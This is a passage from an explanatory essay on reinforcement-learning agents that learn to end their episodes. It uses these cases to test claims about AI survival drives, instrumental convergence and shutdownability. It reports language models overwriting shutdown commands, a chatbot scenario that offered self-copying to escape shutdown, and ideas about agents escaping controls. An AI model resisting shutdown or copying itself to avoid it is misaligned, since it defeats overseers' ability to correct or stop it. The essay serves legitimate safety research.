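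Freire and colleagues tested three programs that implement the same adversarial imitation method. The programs learned without the true rewards, from demonstrations by an expert that prolonged episodes in EarlyTerm+ and ended them early in EarlyTerm−. Two of the programs matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random in EarlyTerm−, because they prolonged episodes there too. The third ended episodes early in both tasks. Each program's built-in bias toward longer or shorter episodes thus outweighed demonstrations of the opposite behaviour.

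Freire and colleagues attribute the difference to the sign of the rewards the programs learn. Different teams wrote the programs, so other differences between them could also matter, which makes this comparison less strict than the one between +0.69 and −0.69. However, each result covers 15 training runs.

Another algorithm in the same tests learned a reward from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Its results varied from expert level to random across training runs, although the algorithm and the task were the same every time. The version that Freire and colleagues tested compares clips of equal length, and in these tasks all such clips earn the same reward, so it learns nothing from the comparisons. The learned reward keeps its random starting values, which happened to favour the right choice in some runs.

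A theorem in *ProRL* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, describes how training produces such a preference. The policy in the theorem can only continue or stop, and it stops with the same probability p at each step. If the average reward per step stays above a fixed positive amount, training by small improvements drives p towards 0 and the episode length towards its limit. For example, with a limit of 10 steps and a reward of 1 per step, reducing p from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the expected return from 2.0 to 6.5. If the reward were −1 per step, the same change would lower the expected return from −2.0 to −6.5, so training would raise p.

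### Staying up with the wrong reward

Reversing the reward doesn't always reverse the behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained Hopper agents with three wrong rewards: 0 on every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward multiplied by −1. Many of these agents still hopped well and stayed up longer than the policy that produced their training data. Some outscored agents trained on the true reward.

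These agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recordings. An offline agent that overestimates an unfamiliar action cannot correct the mistake by trying it. Many offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, giving low values to actions that are rare or absent in the recordings. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises whatever reward it receives while staying within situations the recordings cover. They call this tendency to stay within covered situations a survival instinct.

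One example is a small grid that contains a key and some lava. Recordings in which the agent touched lava stopped at once, while the others continued to the full length of the episode, and an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The algorithm started from the lowest possible value for anything unknown, so it treated a recording that stopped early as if the worst had followed. It learned to go to the key with all three wrong rewards, whereas an agent that only copied the recorded actions failed.

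An ending therefore has a different value than it does in ordinary training. If a negated reward gives the agent −1 on every step and γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100. An agent that has learned from experience that nothing follows a fall gives falling a value of 0, so it falls. A pessimistic agent with no record of what follows a fall may assume falling is worth −100 or less, so it has no reason to fall.

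Li and colleagues removed the records of episode endings from the Hopper and two-legged walker data when they trained with wrong rewards. They tested the effect of this removal with the true reward. The experiment therefore does not show that an agent would stay up under a negated reward if its training data included the fact that falling ends the episode, and with it the losses. A stricter test would restore the endings, with a value of 0, and retrain on the negated reward.

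The recordings matter as much as the pessimism. In one of the Hopper datasets, poor runs ended in a fall, which made a run's score almost proportional to its length, so an agent could hop well just by staying close to the long runs. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, every recorded run lasted 1,000 steps, so length provided no guidance. HalfCheetah agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that produced the recordings or a direct copy of it. The effect also weakened for Hopper and the walker when the recordings came from many different policies, which gave the agents more ways to stay within the data.

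The same tendency can lead an agent to finish an episode. In 15 robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues treated successful recordings as if the robot could stay in the finished state forever, while failed recordings timed out after 500 steps. Agents trained with two strongly pessimistic algorithms generally completed the tasks at least as often as agents that copied the recordings, even with random or negated rewards. Those rewards were never negative, so the long failed runs generally had higher returns than the short successful ones. "Survival" means staying in states where the recorded data continue, which may require keeping a robot upright or completing a task.

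These results show that avoiding an ending does not always depend on the reward for continuing. But this effect requires pessimism and suitable recordings, whereas the Atari, Crafter and locomotion agents in earlier sections learned by acting.

### Indifference to episode length

A reward can also train an agent to favour neither long nor short episodes. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested this as a way to keep future AI systems from resisting shutdown. They define preference by behaviour alone, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it and has no preference if it chooses at random.

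In the paper's main example, an agent has four steps to collect coins in a small grid. A button adds four steps, which is enough to reach a coin worth 3. Without the button, the best coin within reach is worth 2. Ordinary training rewards the agent with the value of the coins it collects, so it gets more reward by pressing the button.

The alternative reward makes an episode length less profitable the more often the agent has chosen it. The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same grid, and in episode i a coin of value c earns

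λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier episodes in the series that had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected at the chosen length, and λ is a constant set to 0.9. If the agent has played three long episodes and one short one, a long fifth episode multiplies its reward by 0.9 and a short one by about 1.11. The agent can't see which episode of the series it is in, so it can't just alternate between long and short. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose a length at random, with equal probability for each, and then collect as much as possible at that length.

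Neutrality is 0 if an agent always chooses the same episode length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two. The ten agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0.199, which corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time, and they pressed the button almost every time. The ten trained with the alternative reward scored 0.9945. They collected the coin worth 3 after pressing the button and the coin worth 2 otherwise.

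Splitting its choices evenly reduces the points an agent collects from an average of 3 per episode to 2.5, before discounting. The paper's measure of usefulness doesn't reflect this loss, because it counts only the share of available coins the agent collects at the length it chose. The two groups scored similarly on that measure, at 0.936 for the ordinary reward and 0.900 for the alternative.

A tiny bonus can break a tie between continuing and ending, but the alternative reward counteracts such an advantage. If one length offers ten times as much as the other, the advantage disappears once the agent has chosen it about 22 more times than the other in the series, because each extra choice multiplies its relative reward by 0.9, and 0.9²² is about 0.1. In a separate grid, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and varied the value of one coin from a hundredth to a hundred times that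 of the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 whenever neither coin was worth more than ten times the other, so the agents still chose the less frequent length at least 11% of the time.

Thornley and colleagues stored their policies as tables for a few grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trained neural networks on many grids and tested them on new ones, with five training runs for each combination of algorithm and reward. Agents had a neutrality of 0.000 with the ordinary reward, compared with 0.747 for PPO and 0.769 for a second algorithm, A2C, with the alternative reward. The alternative reward also raised usefulness on the new grids, by 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

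These comparisons keep the grids and the training algorithm fixed, but they change more than the sign of the reward, which now depends on what the agent did in earlier episodes. They show that training can make an agent indifferent to episode length, and that agents trained on the ordinary reward preferred long episodes because of the better coins. Pressing the button carried no separate penalty, so the comparisons don't show that an indifferent agent would refuse to give up reward for a longer or shorter run.

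A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, the models read scenarios and chose between the default running time and a longer one. The test scenarios instead let them change the odds of an early shutdown by accepting lower-quality work. In one, a speech would score 4 points if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, with a 40% chance of the late shutdown. The model could raise that chance to 70% by accepting one point less in both cases.

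Paying raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that only maximised its score would pay. Before training, Qwen's average probability of paying was 62% and Llama's was 42%. Training on the alternative reward lowered these to 30% and 23%, even though the training scenarios included no such gambles. The models only chose between lettered options, and their choices did not affect how long they ran, so the test measures how they answer questions about shutdown, not how they behave when facing it.

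## Is the end of an episode a death for the agent?

An agent that walks into lava soon starts again on a new map. In tests by Naderi and colleagues, one saved copy of the Crafter agent died in lava about 6,900 times, and its network stayed the same throughout. One could therefore object that such agents don't end themselves, because they only end one game and then play another.

The objection is right about the network, but more than a game can stop when an episode ends. Sometimes only a life or an attempt ends, and later reward still counts. In other cases, the reward that counts towards the return stops too. The policy itself would stop if an action erased the network and every copy of it. The table sorts the main cases by how much stops in each. It includes Claude and the Pac-Man search program, although neither learned to lose through reward.

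| Case | Only a life or attempt | The reward that counts | The policy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed death in Road Runner | Very probably | – | – |
| Jump with an enemy in Q*bert | Yes | – | – |
| Claude's lost battles in Pokémon | Yes | – | – |
| Lava in Crafter | – | Yes | – |
| Wolf running into a rock | – | Yes | – |
| Pac-Man rushing at a ghost | – | Yes | – |
| Agent leaving the room | – | Yes | – |
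| Pendulum pushed past its limit | – | Yes | – |
| Four-legged robot ending episodes early | – | Yes | – |
| Grid agents taking the nearest exit | – | Yes | – |

No known case belongs in the last column. The idealised agent AIμ would belong there, because death leaves it with no further observations or actions, but it exists only in proofs. However, training scores the step into lava in Crafter as if nothing followed it, much as Martin and colleagues treat death. The environment does restart, but the return that makes lava attractive excludes everything after the restart.

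### The policy and the process that trains it

A policy acts within an episode, and its score comes from the rewards that count in that episode. The learning process runs across episodes and changes the policy to favour whatever scored well, which can include ending the episode early.

The Crafter experiment ran 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, and PPO updated the network after every 64 steps in each copy, or 65,536 steps in total. The saved agent's episodes lasted about 944 steps on average. If its training episodes were similar, about 69 of them ended before each update, roughly 48 in lava.

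Suppose the critic predicts a return of −0.2 just before the agent steps into lava. The step earns a reward of 0 and ends the episode, so the return is 0.2 better than predicted, and PPO makes the agent more likely to step into lava when it meets similar situations in later episodes. Similarly, variants of the four-legged robot's network that ended their episodes early scored well, so they had more influence on the next round of training.

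The last column of the table is empty partly because trial and error could not reinforce an action that erased a policy and every copy of it. No network would be left to update. Engineers could get round this by keeping a backup and scoring the erasure like any other ending. The empty column is therefore not evidence that trained agents would avoid erasing themselves.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period after an action within which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the action's consequences. In Crafter, both end when the agent enters the lava. They differed in experiments by Burda and colleagues, where the game ended but curiosity rewards from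 the next game still counted towards the score of earlier actions. If "death" means the point after which later events no longer affect an action's score, it is the end of the incentivized episode.

The report also warns that training on a short period can still produce a model with longer-term goals. The length of the incentivized episode shows which consequences shaped the policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy is indifferent to what happens afterward.

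### A detour or a cut-off

An agent that dies in Road Runner loses some time and then goes on collecting points that count. An agent that walks into lava in Crafter gets no further reward, and neither does a walking robot whose fall ends its episode. Whether a fall delays the robot's reward or ends it depends on how engineers count the reward.

*RVI-SAC* (2024) presents a method for training robots to maximise their average reward per step. If a fall ends everything, the robot receives 0 forever afterwards, and its long-run average falls to 0 however well it walked before. The method therefore resets the robot after a fall, lets the run continue and charges a cost for each reset, which it adjusts automatically during training. The long-run average is then

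ρ − λf

where ρ is the average reward per step without the charge, λ is the cost of a reset and f is the share of steps on which the robot resets.

Whether a robot benefits from falling can depend on whether engineers count the reward it receives afterward. If reward stops at the fall and γ = 0.99, a robot that expects r points on every step gives up about r/(1 − γ), or 100r, by falling. A beginner that loses 0.3 points per step therefore saves about 30 points, while a skilled robot that earns 6 points per step gives up about 600. If later reward counts and the robot carries on as before, both lose only the points lost in the reset and a little time, so the beginner no longer has a reason to fall and the skilled robot has a much weaker reason to stay up.

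Wan and colleagues tested skilled robots of this kind. They trained five simulated robots with four algorithms, ten times each, and subtracted 10 points for every reset. Some agents learned only from reward before a reset, and others also learned from reward after it. A humanoid robot trained with the SAC algorithm reset an average of 1.4 times in 10,000 steps when later reward did not count and 163.5 times when it did. It also earned more when later reward counted, 8.01 points per step compared with 6.16. With f = 163.5/10,000 and λ = 10, the resets reduced its reward by only about 0.16 points per step.

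Wan and colleagues think the robots fell more because they moved more aggressively, which earned more reward but made falls likelier. The falls may therefore have been an accepted risk rather than a goal. They weren't necessary for a high score either. In a further comparison, raising the penalty for a reset from 1 point to 100 cut the humanoid's resets from 215.3 to 2.2, while its reward before the penalty stayed at about 7.6 points per step. Most, but not all, of the other robots also reset less often at the higher penalty.

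Wan and colleagues also let some agents control resets directly, through an extra action that set the probability of a reset. They give the example of a cleaning robot that gets trapped by cables and asks someone to put it back on its charging dock. It would be odd to call that request a suicide, although it ends the attempt just as a fall does.

Crafter is unusual because ending an episode early can increase the agent's return whether or not reward from later episodes counts. When only reward before the lava death counts, the agent avoids losing points for its health. If later reward counted, the agent would also gain a new map with all 22 achievements available again. If it earned about 20 points at an even rate over the first 300 steps, roughly its pace in the episode described earlier, a restart would be worth about 6 points at γ = 0.99. The 2-point penalty that stopped the lava deaths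 would then probably be too small.

Retraining an agent after changing whether rewards and penalties count past the end of an episode would therefore help to tell detours from cut-offs. An agent that dies to replay a level should stop doing so if rewards after the death no longer count. If a robot falls to escape penalties, making them resume after the reset should stop the behavior.

### Does the agent need an idea of its own ending?

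A policy can learn to end episodes without any representation of an ending. It only needs to connect situations with actions, such as stepping towards nearby lava when food is low. The Crafter agent has no memory of earlier steps, so it cannot recall that previous episodes ended in lava or that new ones followed. This counts equally against saying that it knowingly kills itself and that it quits because it expects to play again.

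Training taught the agent's networks more than a few crude reflexes, since the critic's predictions reflect some of the conditions under which the agent gains points or stays healthy. Naderi and colleagues changed one or two details of a scene and checked how the predicted value changed. In 95.6% of 3,483 scenes, the value was highest when the agent both faced a diamond and had the iron pickaxe needed to collect it. In 99.3% of another set of scenes, the critic gave a ripe plant a higher value than an unripe one. Nearby water usually added most to the value when the agent was both thirsty and low on health.

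A predicted value is a single number for all future reward. An agent about to die and an agent facing a long life with nothing to gain or lose both have a value of 0, so the value alone cannot show whether the network distinguishes them. The critic also doesn't choose the actions. PPO uses the critic's predictions to update the policy during training, and the trained policy can then act without them. A negative prediction just before the lava may help explain how the habit formed, but it doesn't show that the agent considered its future and decided to end the episode.

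Researchers could use the same method to test how the critic treats lava, by taking scenes in which the agent is starving beside lava and replacing the lava with solid rock. If the predicted value fell, the critic would be treating lava as a way to avoid losses. Even then, it might represent lava only as a place where losses stop, without representing that the agent also stops.

### Is reward the agent's goal?

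An agent may quit because quitting increased its reward during training, without trying to obtain reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against confusing the cause of a behaviour with its aim. Reward changes the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations, but the resulting agent need not think about reward or care about it.

In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognise, pick up and drop the rubbish. The robot could later learn what the button does and still have no reason to seize it, because training never strengthened any decisions aimed at the button.

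Training selects agents with high reward, and one objection is that it should therefore produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If an agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours heading for red objects as strongly as seeking reward.

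Similarly, the Crafter agent may have learned to approach lava when its supplies run low without aiming to die or to avoid a penalty. The reward explains only why training strengthened this behaviour.

A later note on the essay restricts the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from experience without planning ahead. PPO, which trained the Crafter agent, is one of them. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is easy to see for programs that compare predicted scores before each move, such as the Pac-Man search program. Turner also accepts that AIXI explicitly maximises reward.

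The disagreement matters most when circumstances change. Suppose someone gives the Crafter agent unlimited health, so that it no longer loses points from hunger. A planner that maximised predicted reward and knew about the change would have no losses to avoid by ending the episode. A policy that had only learned to approach lava when its food was low would still walk into it. Death isn't the agent's goal in either account, since even the planner would end the episode as a means of getting a higher return.

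### Avoiding a reset is not self-preservation either

If a reset is not a death, an agent that avoids one isn't preserving itself, because its policy would have survived the reset anyway. The curious agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, for example, learned to stay alive in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. As bricks disappear, the pattern becomes more complicated and less predictable, which earns curiosity reward. Losing the last life brings back the full wall of bricks, which the agents had seen many times, so dying earned them little.

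The same standard applies to language models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which models were told to shut down partway through a series of maths problems. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. This is a failure of control whatever its cause. But the shutdown would have stopped one run of the model without erasing its network, so the result doesn't show that the model was protecting its own existence. A model that tried to prevent the deletion of every copy of its network would be avoiding something much closer to death.

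### Why the number of cases says little about frequency

The number of published cases cannot show whether self-termination is common or rare, because those cases are not a random sample of trained agents. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of machine behaviour that surprised researchers, and they write that such stories mostly circulate informally and are seldom formally published. Researchers have little reason to report an agent that plays on as expected. Cases of self-termination can also go unreported, since an engineer whose robot keeps falling may add a survival bonus and never report the failed runs.

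Summerfield and colleagues describe a similar problem in research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers noted the most impressive signs their animals made, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted every exchange with the chimpanzee Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting many of the signs without realising it.

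The equivalent for self-termination would be to choose a set of games and rewards in advance, train many agents on each and count how many learn to quit. The share of lava deaths in Crafter comes from a single trained network. The experiments by Wan and colleagues come closer, because they cover many training runs and include robots that rarely fell as well as those that fell often. However, their counts cover all resets, without separating deliberate falls from accidents.

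## Do these cases count against a survival drive?

An agent might stay alive because it has a survival drive, because staying alive is a means to something else, or because training taught it to avoid low-value states. All three lead to the same behaviour when staying alive brings more reward than ending the episode. Self-termination is useful evidence because it occurs when ending the episode brings more reward, and a survival drive should keep the agent going even then.

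### What each reading predicts

As before, E is the reward for ending the episode and C is the best value of continuing. The table has two rows for the survival drive. An overriding drive makes the agent continue whatever the rewards are, while a limited one works like a fixed bonus for not ending the episode.

| Reading | E below C | E equal to C | E above C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding survival drive | Continue | Continue | Continue |
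| Limited survival drive | Continue | Continue | End only if the gain exceeds the drive |
| Instrumental goal | Continue | Either | End |
| Learned low values | Continue | Either | End, where training has shown that it pays |

Every row of the table is consistent with agents staying alive when they earn more reward by continuing. Examples are the Crafter agent with the 2-point penalty for dying and the imitation learners that received +0.69 on every step and never finished their tasks. Only behaviour in the last two columns can distinguish the readings. When ending the episode gave more reward, the first Crafter agent walked into lava, the four-legged robot of Yang and colleagues learned to end its episodes early, and agents that lost 0.69 points per step headed for the nearest door, so none of these agents can have had an overriding survival drive.

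A limited survival drive is harder to rule out. People have a survival drive, yet some die for a cause or take their own lives. Martin and colleagues open their paper with David Hume's remark that misfortune can "render life a burthen, and make it worse even than annihilation". Similarly, walking into lava doesn't show that an agent lacks a survival drive.

The rewards limit how strong a survival drive could be. At full health, the Crafter agent could lose at most 0.9 points by staying alive until it starved, slightly less than the 1 point it earns for a single achievement. A drive worth more than 0.9 points should therefore have kept it out of the lava. This limit assumes that the policy reliably chose the higher-value option, since a badly trained policy might end the episode despite a stronger drive.

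Experimenters could measure a limited survival drive by finding the reward at which agents switch to ending their episodes. In the corridor, an agent with no drive should start stepping into the pit when the reward per step falls below −0.25. A drive worth 1 point would move the switch to −0.5, just as a 1-point penalty for falling does. The published comparisons mostly use two widely separated rewards, which shows that behaviour reverses but not at what reward.

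Ties, where ending and continuing earn the same reward, would be an even more sensitive test, because even the smallest drive should lead the agent to favour continuing. Little of the evidence comes from ties. The agents that Thornley and colleagues trained to be indifferent to episode length chose long and short episodes about equally often, but their reward corrects any preference for one length, so it would also have hidden a weak drive.

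The cases are weaker evidence on whether agents avoid endings as a means to something else or because they have learned to assign endings a low value. Both explanations predict that an agent will quit in familiar situations when quitting brings more reward. The Crafter agent fits both, since it met lava throughout its training. Claude's lost battles in Pokémon are closer to means-end reasoning, but Claude had not learned to lose from a reward, so its case is little evidence about the other agents.

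### The argument from evolution

Some researchers reject the idea of a survival drive in AI, arguing that such drives come from evolution, not from intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued this in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that AI systems never went through natural selection and so "did not need to evolve a survival instinct". In a passage quoted in the essay *The Selfish Machine*, they add that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled". Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, draws a similar contrast between real systems and the computer in the film *2001*, which begs an astronaut not to disconnect it.

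Self-termination supports part of this argument. The Crafter agent could find food, make tools and sometimes mine diamonds, but it still walked into lava. Evidently, an agent can be skilled at a task without having an overriding drive to survive.

The cases also show that selection alone doesn't produce a survival drive. The evolution strategy that trained Yang and colleagues' robot favoured networks that ended their episodes early, because this raised their return. In nature, by contrast, an animal that dies young usually leaves fewer offspring.

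A survival drive could still enter an AI system without natural selection. Designers could build one in. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, derived a reward meant to produce survival and tested it on an agent in a nine-square grid. The agent's battery ran down by 1% per step, and it had to find food to recharge. Its reward on each step was

r = log(probability of surviving the next step)

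A probability is never above 1, so this reward is never above 0. At a battery level of 60 the agent loses nothing, while at 20 it loses 1.6 points per step. The agent learned to survive, but Yoshida's derivation counts reward over a fixed number of steps. If death ended the count with a value of 0, as it does in Crafter, the same reward would favour dying.

AI systems could also copy a survival drive from creatures that evolved one. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that a digital mind created from a human brain might inherit human motives. Language models learn instead from human writing, much of it by people who wanted to live. The agents in Crafter and the simulated walkers learned from rewards in their own environments, so their behaviour can't show whether language models have picked up a survival drive from human writing.

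### Survival as a means to an end

The best-known arguments that AI systems will try to survive treat survival as a means to other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in a 2008 paper on what he called basic AI drives. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he summarized it with the example of a chess player, for which "being turned off means that you play no chess". A machine whose goal is to play good chess therefore has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off.

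Omohundro defined drives in 2008 as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", which allows for exceptions when designers counteract the tendency. Bostrom quotes this definition but thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He notes that most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

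Bostrom's version of the survival-drive argument applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. Such agents can often do more to achieve their goals if they still exist, so "under a fairly wide range of conditions" they would "care instrumentally to some degree about their own survival". He also names exceptions. Designers could give an agent no final interest in surviving, and a software agent that can easily copy itself might have little reason to protect any particular copy.

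Agents that quit when quitting serves their goals fit this account. A Crafter agent that has completed all its achievements can gain nothing by continuing, so Bostrom's reason for surviving no longer applies. Agents that quit with achievements still to complete fit it less well, because a better player might have gained by continuing. Bostrom's argument is about agents that recognise what would serve their goals, and he expects more intelligent agents to be better at this.

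A comment on Boudry's essay, posted at Human Progress, offers an intelligent drone as a counterexample. The drone's instructions are to find a target and blow itself up, so it has no instinct for self-preservation unless someone programs one. This is a good reply to the claim that all intelligent agents must value survival. But the drone would still have a reason to avoid being shot down until it reached its target.

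People who argue that AI systems would pursue survival as an instrumental goal sometimes also describe it as a drive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a test in which a chatbot was told to promote renewable energy at all costs, then read a company email saying that the company had abandoned that aim and would therefore shut it down. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself to another server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded from such tests that the systems "want to survive like we do". When asked whether the model had a survival instinct, he said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals would realise that it needed to survive. His answer supports the claim that survival is an instrumental goal, which is weaker than the claim that the systems want to survive as humans do.

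*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) presents another version of the argument, predicting that an agent trained in an open-ended game will avoid ending the game because it could no longer affect its reward afterwards. The Crafter agent shows that this holds only when continuing yields more reward than ending.

### How many goals favour survival?

The instrumental argument is that survival is useful for most goals, so a few agents that quit can't refute it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave "most" a precise meaning. A reward function assigns a number to every state. For any reward function, they considered every way of reassigning its numbers to the states and asked how often an action is optimal across all those versions.

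Their result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an endless run. In the long run, this average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on rewards collected along the way. If the agent can either enter a terminal state or settle in one of several other places, avoiding the terminal state is optimal for at least half of the reassignments. In Pac-Man, dying immediately leaves one possible final configuration, while staying alive leaves thousands. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble Pac-Man's actual score.

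A simpler case shows where the result comes from. Suppose an agent can either enter a terminal state immediately or go to any of nine other states, and can stay in the one it chooses. If the ten rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so ending immediately is best one time in ten. With 99 other states, it would be best one time in a hundred. This holds even if the agent places no value on survival itself, because ending the episode rules out all the other states.

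*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the guaranteed share in a small example from half to three-quarters. They also suggest, without calculating the figure, that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

### What the count assumes about rewards

The one-in-ten figure depends on how the ending is scored. Turner and colleagues treat the terminal state like any other state where the agent can stay, so the agent collects that state's reward on every step forever. Ordinary training instead scores everything after an ending as 0. The next table shows how often ending immediately is best under each rule, assuming nine alternatives and that every reward in the stated range is equally likely.

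| Range of rewards | Ending keeps its own reward | Ending pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10% | 0% |
| −1 to 1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| −0.9 to 0.1 | 10% | 39% |
| −1 to 0 | 10% | 100% |

If ending the episode gives a reward of 0, it is the best choice only when all nine alternatives have negative rewards. With a range from −1 to 1, each is negative half the time, so the chance that all nine are negative is (1/2)⁹, or about 0.2%. With a range from −0.9 to 0.1, the chance is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The middle column never changes because shifting the range also shifts the terminal state's reward. In the last column, the same shift can turn an agent that never ends its episode into one that always does, as in the theorems of Martin and colleagues.

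The count also treats every reassignment as equally likely. Suppose the terminal state has a reward of 0 and each of the nine alternatives has a reward of −1. Shuffling these rewards gives ten different reward functions, and only one of them puts the 0 on the terminal state. But a designer who penalizes the agent for every step until the episode ends produces that one, so it can be very common in practice.

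Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify good ones. Their theorem is compatible with the lava deaths and the falling robots because it allows a minority of reward functions to favour ending the episode. It does not estimate how often people will choose one of these. Designers can also encourage survival by adding bonuses for continuing, so robots that receive them may avoid endings more often than they would if reward functions were drawn at random.

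### More options do not always mean survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that goals are random and asks whether such goals favour survival. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and draws the strength of her desire for each possible outcome at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. So if one of the two options is to die, random desires give no reason to expect her to live.

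A bias appears when one option leads to further choices. In a game Gallow calls Take or Wait, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes and she cares only about which one she gets, she should take the first only when it is the best of the ten, which happens one time in ten. The arithmetic is the same as in the count with nine other end states.

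But keeping options open can be dangerous. Gallow's next example offers Sia a choice between a safe option that keeps her alive but ends the game and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, and Gallow argues that a Sia with random desires who commits to a whole plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. In Pac-Man, keeping options open means surviving because death removes nearly all of them, whereas in the roulette game the safe option removes them.

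Gallow also questions whether agents are likely to pursue something just because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one, because trying takes time and might fail. Similarly, a diamond in Crafter can be useful but too far away to justify the hunger the agent would suffer in reaching it.

Gallow's criticism also has limits, because Gallow assumes that Sia may care about anything, including how she reaches an outcome, and that all such desires are equally likely. An agent trained to do useful work over a long period has a much narrower range of goals, many of which require it to keep running. Gallow accepts that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets this aside to examine the general thesis.

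### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues describe agents that have a reward function and follow it perfectly. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) instead consider an agent that has learned some goal from training, and ask what it would do in a new situation where it can shut down. Many goals may fit the same training. In their example, the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that had learned to reach the end would behave the same as one that had learned to find the coin until someone moved the coin.

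Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative and that the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once. If the agent can receive another state's reward repeatedly, a goal can make shutdown the best action in the new situation only if the shutdown state's reward is higher. Swapping the two rewards gives a goal that makes continuing best, because the repeatable state now has the larger reward. Neither state appeared in training, so if the original goal fits the training, the swapped goal fits it equally well.

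With n such repeatable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour continuing. If all goals that fit the training are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least

n/(n + 1)

With nine repeatable states, this is nine times in ten.

The swap can fail if rewards are negative. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of −1 once, while each of nine alternatives gives −2 on every step. With γ = 0.99, staying in any alternative forever gives a discounted total of about −200. If the shutdown reward is swapped with that of one alternative, shutdown gives −2 and that alternative totals about −100, so shutdown is best both before and after the swap. Krakovna and Kramar list nonnegative rewards among their simplifying assumptions, so this example doesn't contradict their result, but the result doesn't cover agents that quit to avoid step penalties. Most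 of these agents also acted in situations they had met in training, whereas the proof concerns a new situation from which the agent can't reach any familiar state.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that all goals compatible with an agent's training are equally likely, because it implies that training has no influence on what the agent does in states it hasn't seen. In Thorstad's example, someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. Trained networks likewise respond to features that new situations share with old ones, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may also honour them in new ones.

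This is a strong objection to equal probabilities, but it doesn't show whether a trained agent will tend to avoid death or seek it. The same kind of generalisation could make an agent that has avoided death in hundreds of games avoid it in the next one, or make the first Crafter agent seek lava on a new map. Once we drop the equal probabilities, counting possible goals isn't enough, and we need to know what the agent learned and how its training resembles the new situation.

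### Agents that want to be shut down

Reward can also make agents seek shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that, under several conditions on its preferences, an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button will reliably try to cause or prevent the press, depending on which outcome it prefers. Thornley regards both as failures, because a useful agent should leave the button to its operators.

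In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose to use the second tendency deliberately by building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that reinforcement learning could produce such systems. The Crafter agent supports this to some extent, since it learned to seek an ending without anyone intending it. They also argue that the design would avoid some dangerous instrumental goals. An agent with this goal has less reason to resist its operators' attempts to turn it off.

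Their third argument is that a system that gained the ability to change its own code or escape its controls could use that ability to shut itself down. The shutdown would alert operators to the dangerous ability. Martin and colleagues suggested a similar tripwire based on negative rewards.

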